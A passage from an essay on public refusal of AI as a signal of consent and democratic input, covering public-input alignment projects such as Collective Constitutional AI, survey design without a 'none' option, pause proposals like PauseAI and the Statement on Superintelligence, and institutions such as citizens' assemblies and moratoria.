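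The most troubling objection is that refusal can deny benefits to other people, as critics of the campaign against golden rice argued. A patient who needs an AI system to find a tumour early has not consented to go without it. This is a strong reason to limit vetoes over what others may use, but a much weaker reason to limit personal refusals, because a woman who asks a human doctor to read her scan does not usually prevent the next patient from choosing the software.

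### Where the argument succeeds

The argument that refusal shows a lack of public consent mostly fails for a chatbot that people choose and can leave. Refusal shows that some people do not want the product, and the rest have consented to use it, at least if the company was honest about what it does with their conversations. Employees and students who must use it have a stronger complaint, mainly against their employer or school.

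A company that adds AI to an existing product needs to give users clear notice and an easy way to turn it off. Without these, continued use is weak evidence of consent, but the harm may be too small for the lack of consent to matter much. For example, lack of consent to an AI email assistant matters more if the assistant sends private messages to the company's servers than if it only suggests spellings.

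The argument is strongest for hiring software. Applying for a job is not consent to the software, because applicants often don't know about it and can seldom avoid it. They may also be rejected because of it, and an employer could offer one applicant a human reviewer without withdrawing the software from the others.

In welfare and policing, refusal shows that claimants and suspects have not consented, but officials' power to decide never depended on their consent. The better complaint is that officials used AI without specific legal authority and without giving people a warning, reasons or a proper appeal. A government can answer that complaint by providing these, even if some people still refuse.

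People do not consent to AI training merely by publishing work or posts that developers then collect without asking. Developers have grounds to presume consent from people who did not opt out only if those people knew about the option in time and could have used it. Developers may have another legal or moral justification, such as a copyright exception, but they can't describe it as the creators' permission.

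Data centres and dangerous AI models impose risks on people who may never use AI. One neighbour's refusal does not make a data centre illegitimate if residents had a fair vote and share in the benefits. The risk of a global catastrophe, which led Marcus to call for a boycott, is much harder to authorise because nobody could withdraw from it and no existing body represents everyone exposed to it. A developer cannot claim that its customers have accepted that risk for everyone else.

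## Refusal as a democratic input to alignment

Alignment means making AI systems act according to people's intentions and values, so developers need to find out what people value. They can ask the public how an AI system should behave, or whether anyone should build or deploy it at all. For example, a parent may think that an AI tutor should never write a child's essay, and also that the school should not have an AI tutor. When AI companies have consulted the public, they have mostly asked how systems should behave, not whether to build or deploy them.

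Ordinary customer feedback has a similar gap. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 60 like it. If 30 of the other 40 stop using it, satisfaction among users rises from 60% to 86% (60 of 70), even though the chatbot has not improved. A developer that trains its next model on users' ratings learns only from the people who stayed.

### Public input on how AI behaves

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer writes principles (a "constitution") and trains a model to prefer responses that fit them. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and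 discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter attracted spam.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

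score = estimated share of group A who agree × estimated share of group B who agree

If 95% of group A and 50% of group B support a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is below the cut-off of 0.723. If group A is twice as large as group B, the statement misses the cut-off even though 80% of all participants agree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is broadly right, although the score lets a sizeable minority block a rule that most people want.

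The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

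Participants could reject any rule but not the chatbot itself, which, according to the instructions, "will be widely used". Someone could have typed "Do not release this chatbot", but moderators removed requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, and would presumably have removed this one too. The request also does not fit the form required for training, "Choose the response that...".

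The researchers also chose the number of rules without regard to how much people agreed. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. Agreement was high, but a public that agreed on very little would still have produced a constitution of similar length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not seek public input on organisational or governance decisions, and warn that their work could distract from those decisions.

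OpenAI set similar limits in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI should follow, each with at least 500 participants. OpenAI restricted the grants to model behaviour, because researchers could test a proposed rule by comparing two versions of a model, and encouraged questions that could not be answered with yes or no. Some of its suggested questions still left room for refusal. One asked in which cases, "if any", AI assistants should offer emotional support, so participants could answer "none". Teams could also propose their own questions. But the results did not bind OpenAI, even though the same announcement said decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

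Nearly 1,000 teams applied to OpenAI's grant program, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Rappler reports that 85% of participants in Collective Dialogues, one of the winning projects, supported a clause requiring regular updates to any policy they chose. Taking part also made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI.

OpenAI went on to consult people directly for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts and ranked four prepared responses to each. The company compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because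 they weren't feasible. It did not check with the participants that the changes matched what they had meant.

These participants could also mark a response as unacceptable, and they did so in about 27% of 18,384 assessments. They still had to rank the responses they marked unacceptable. One person marked all four answers to a question about eating beef as unacceptable and ranked them anyway.

A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), scored responses against criteria that the participants had rated or written themselves, such as "Give a factual reply only". For each prompt, 982 people ranked the favourite response from the first study alongside two rewrites of it. In pairwise comparisons, they preferred the response that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time. People had more freedom when writing criteria than when ranking responses, since they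 could demand that the chatbot decline a request. However, their criteria still applied only to how a chatbot should answer, not to whether it should be deployed.

The companies had good reasons to ask about behaviour. A developer can test a rule about tone within weeks, and a panel of 1,000 people has no authority to shut down a product that hundreds of millions use. But the results are not evidence that the public supports deployment. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but people cannot control how AI is used by ranking chatbot responses.

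### The missing "none"

Suppose a school plans to introduce an AI tutor and asks 100 parents whether it should answer homework questions with hints only, a full answer once the pupil has tried, or a full answer at once. Forty of the parents do not want an AI tutor at all. If the form does not let them say so, most of them choose "hints only" because it gives the tutor the smallest role.

| | Votes without "none" | Votes with "none" |
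|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 45 | 15 |
| Full answer after an attempt | 30 | 25 |
| Full answer at once | 25 | 20 |
| No AI tutor | Not offered | 40 |

Without a "none" option, the head teacher could truthfully report that all 100 parents had chosen a version of the tutor and that "hints only" was the favourite. The 40 opponents would look like supporters. The result would also mislead the school about what supporters want, because "hints only" is the least popular choice among the 60 parents who want a tutor.

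Adding "none" to the list causes a different problem. "None" comes first with 40 votes because the 60 parents who want a tutor split their votes three ways. It would be fairer to ask first whether the school should have a tutor, and then how the tutor should behave if the school gets one. The tutor would win by 60 to 40. All 100 parents could then vote on its behaviour, and "hints only" would win with 45. The opponents would lose the first vote but still influence how the tutor treats their children.

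The school would also have to explain what "none" means, because "never", "not yet" and "not without a human alternative" call for different decisions. Some parents might want extra time with a human teacher instead, while others might accept the tutor after it has been tried elsewhere for a year.

### Refusal compared with other public signals

People can refuse a system even if nobody has asked for their opinion. Refusing also requires them to give something up, so it indicates how strongly they feel, which a survey answer does not. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publicised a poll of Americans. The discussion under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes the poll's finding that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at least until someone proves it safe.

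Far fewer people act on such views. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful models, drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Two weeks later, hundreds marched through London. In September, about two dozen people protested outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Turnout alone doesn't show whether most of the 64% lack strong feelings or feel strongly but doubt that a march would help.

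Refusing is also harder for some people than for others, so refusal is a poor measure of how strongly people object. A designer with plenty of clients can drop an AI tool in an afternoon. An employee who does the same may lose her job, so she might keep using the tool even if she hates it more than the designer does. If a developer treated refusals as votes, it would hear most from people with savings, spare time and alternatives.

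Refusers are not a representative sample of the public. In 2003 the British government held hundreds of local meetings as part of a public debate called *GM Nation?*. Some 37,000 people returned feedback forms, and more than half said they never wanted genetically modified crops grown in Britain. In a representative survey that year, only about a third opposed GM food, and roughly four in ten were neither for nor against it. The organisers also held discussions with people who had not volunteered, and they became more wary as they learned more. The feedback forms therefore overstated how many people objected, but the wider public shared some of the activists' concerns.

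It can also be unclear what people are refusing. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, which invited people to the December march in London, listed concerns including misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and pressure on public services. A head count does not show which of these the marchers most wanted to stop.

Surveys, referendums and citizens' assemblies have different weaknesses. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear evidence and debate before making recommendations.

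| | Whose views count | Cost of taking part | How clear the object is | Whether people can say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Those able to withhold something | From a few seconds to a job | Often unclear | Yes, if they can afford it |
| Survey | A sample, ideally representative | A few minutes | Depends on the wording | Only if the question allows it |
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | A trip to vote | One fixed question | Yes |
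| Citizens' assembly | A small group chosen by lot | Often several weekends | Clear, with reasons | Only if its remit allows it |

Only 5% of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll supported the status quo, but the poll described it as "fast, unregulated development". Someone who wanted AI companies to continue under tighter rules would be in neither the 5% nor the 64%.

A referendum gives everyone the same fixed choice, but it counts a mild preference and a strong objection equally. A citizens' assembly can find out what would change people's minds, but a group of about 100 is too small to measure public opinion precisely. Whoever sets the assembly's question can also leave out "none" as an option, just as survey designers can.

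Refusal is probably most useful for alerting officials and developers to problems, often ones they had not thought to ask about. After a wave of cancellations or objections, they can use a survey to estimate how many people share the objection and an assembly to work out which terms, if any, would meet it.

### Making public agreement a condition

Some campaigns want public agreement before development continues. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, proposes a halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). An international agency would approve large training runs and deployments under a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the halt would be permanent. Even a safe superintelligence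 would need "strong democratic control", because PauseAI considers it too powerful for one company or country.

The proposal counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than a trillion parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. It exempts narrow systems such as software that diagnoses cancer from images. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the rule would now stop the leading developers from training a successor to almost any of their main models.

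PauseAI does not specify how the public would exercise control. In *Pause World*, the campaigner Elmore suggests that a body like the United Nations could provide democratic oversight through its democratic members and diplomacy with the rest. She adds that even a treaty between the United States and China would represent more of humanity than the present AI race does. That may be true, but such a treaty would leave most of the world's people without a say, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that would sign for them.

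The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, gives the public a more explicit role. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The statement lists more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right.

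The statement would reverse the present default. Companies may now develop superintelligence unless somebody stops them. Under the statement, development would be prohibited until scientists declared superintelligence safe and the public agreed to its development, so public silence would keep the prohibition in place.

Other proposals for a pause give the public no direct role in the decision. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous AI development. It draws on an earlier plan to restrict the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident of their safety. In Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, development continues by default, and a pause begins if AI safety institutes find the risks unacceptable.

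| Proposal | Default | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | No training beyond GPT-4's level | An international agency under a treaty |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No development of superintelligence | Scientists and the public together |
| Plan behind the 2023 draft treaty | No development above a set amount of computing | Experts and policymakers |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Development continues | AI safety institutes |

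The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". Suppose that 70% of people approve in a country of 300 million, and 20% approve in a country of 100 million. A majority of the two populations combined (57.5%) approves, but the smaller country has clearly refused. The statement does not specify whether that would be enough, who would measure approval, or whether people could later withdraw it.

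### Objections to a public veto

Critics of the statement doubted that anyone could carry it out safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, describes the debate in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which he considered worse. He also could not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, endorsed this criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

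Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Tegmark is right that people can agree on a goal before they agree on a law, but Ball is right about enforcement, because it is harder for an inspector to tell what a data centre's computers are working on than to see a child at a factory machine. Scher (2025) proposes a treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* and acknowledges how hard it would be to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work. Signing the statement therefore commits people to a goal, but not to whatever enforcement body a government later proposes.

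Mowshowitz points out that the statement would leave ordinary AI alone, and that its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence for years, so by their own forecasts a prohibition would change little in the meantime. This argument is weaker if developers expect to build superintelligence sooner. One of his readers objected that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both of the statement's conditions. The supporters' best answer is that, unlike superintelligence, the mobile phone was never seriously expected to kill everyone.

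International competition makes it harder for a country to refuse superintelligence alone, because it would give up the benefits and still face the risks of whatever other countries built. PauseAI does not expect any country to hold back for long unless others do. It hopes governments could monitor a ban because only a few companies make advanced chips. But the competition argument applies mainly to developing the most powerful models. If Dutch welfare offices stop using software to score claimants, no other country gains an advantage by scoring its own.

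A high threshold for public approval would also give a minority a veto. If "strong" meant two-thirds, 34% of voters could deny everyone else a technology that might cure diseases. Supporters can reply that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. But a delay would also do permanent harm, because some patients would die before a treatment arrived. The right threshold therefore depends on how likely and how severe the danger is. Two-thirds would be easy to defend if superintelligence had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, but unreasonable for an AI homework tutor.

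PauseAI also has little to withhold if governments ignore it. It wrote that its funding would run out in October 2026, though it organised the November rally after that. It has gained allies with more leverage. PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Christian groups have all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Teachers and actors can refuse to work with an AI system, although their unions' endorsements do not commit them to strike.

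### Institutions that could carry a "no"

A right to a non-AI alternative would let people refuse AI without losing a service. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. The broad wording does not specify which services must keep a human option.

Travellers at American airports have the right to decline facial recognition at security checkpoints and have an officer check their identity documents instead. Senator Jeff Merkley said that when he declined, an officer warned him of a significant delay, which never happened. Such a warning would make many people give in, particularly if they were running late for a flight.

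The human option also costs more per person as fewer people use it. An office that pays a clerk £40,000 a year to serve 4,000 people spends £10 on each. If only 400 people come, the figure rises to £100, and managers will want to cut the clerk's hours. People who depend on the human option would need a legal guarantee of its quality as well as its existence.

Collective bargaining over data would help people whose individual refusal makes no difference to a developer. The Hollywood writers bargained as employees, but most people who supply training data share no employer. Danish news publishers created a joint organisation in 2021 to negotiate with technology companies. It reached agreements with Google and Microsoft over the use of news in search, and in 2024 it threatened to sue OpenAI over the use of its members' work. Because nearly all the publishers joined, a developer that wants Danish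 news cannot easily get it by making them compete with each other for a deal. But competitors who refuse together can break competition law, so such organisations may need legal permission.

Organisations that represent creators need those creators' confidence. In late 2024 the Spanish government proposed letting copyright organisations license works for AI training on behalf of creators who had not joined them, unless those creators opted out. Many artists and writers objected that this would give away their right to refuse, and the government withdrew the plan in January 2025.

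Citizens' assemblies can reject a project if the question they are asked allows it. In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a jury of more than 300 residents under what circumstances, "if any", the state could store other countries' nuclear waste. The government was interested because a royal commission had predicted large profits. Two-thirds of the jury opposed the plan under any circumstances. They doubted the financial forecasts, did not trust the government to manage the project and wanted it to respect Aboriginal people's opposition. The verdict was not binding, and the premier at first suggested a referendum. But the main opposition party soon came out against the plan, and he abandoned it the following year.

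Governments do not always accept an assembly's decision so readily. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly on AI would have more power if its rejection of a deployment automatically delayed it until elected representatives had voted. The final decision would stay with people voters can remove, but they would have to make it openly. Britain has now held what Pull The Plug calls the country's first major citizens' assembly on AI, and the group invited marchers to discuss the results on 5 December.

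A moratorium can bind everyone in a territory, but it needs a stated way to end. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the crops. The moratorium's end did not depend on such a finding, and parliament has extended it repeatedly. Some supporters had other reasons for keeping it that no safety study could address, such as protecting the reputation of Swiss farming.

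Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled an earlier dispute about genetic engineering differently. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and residents feared that dangerous microbes might escape. The city council temporarily halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to examine them. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months and could have recommended a ban. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed with stricter safeguards than the federal government required. The council made those safeguards law the next month, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.
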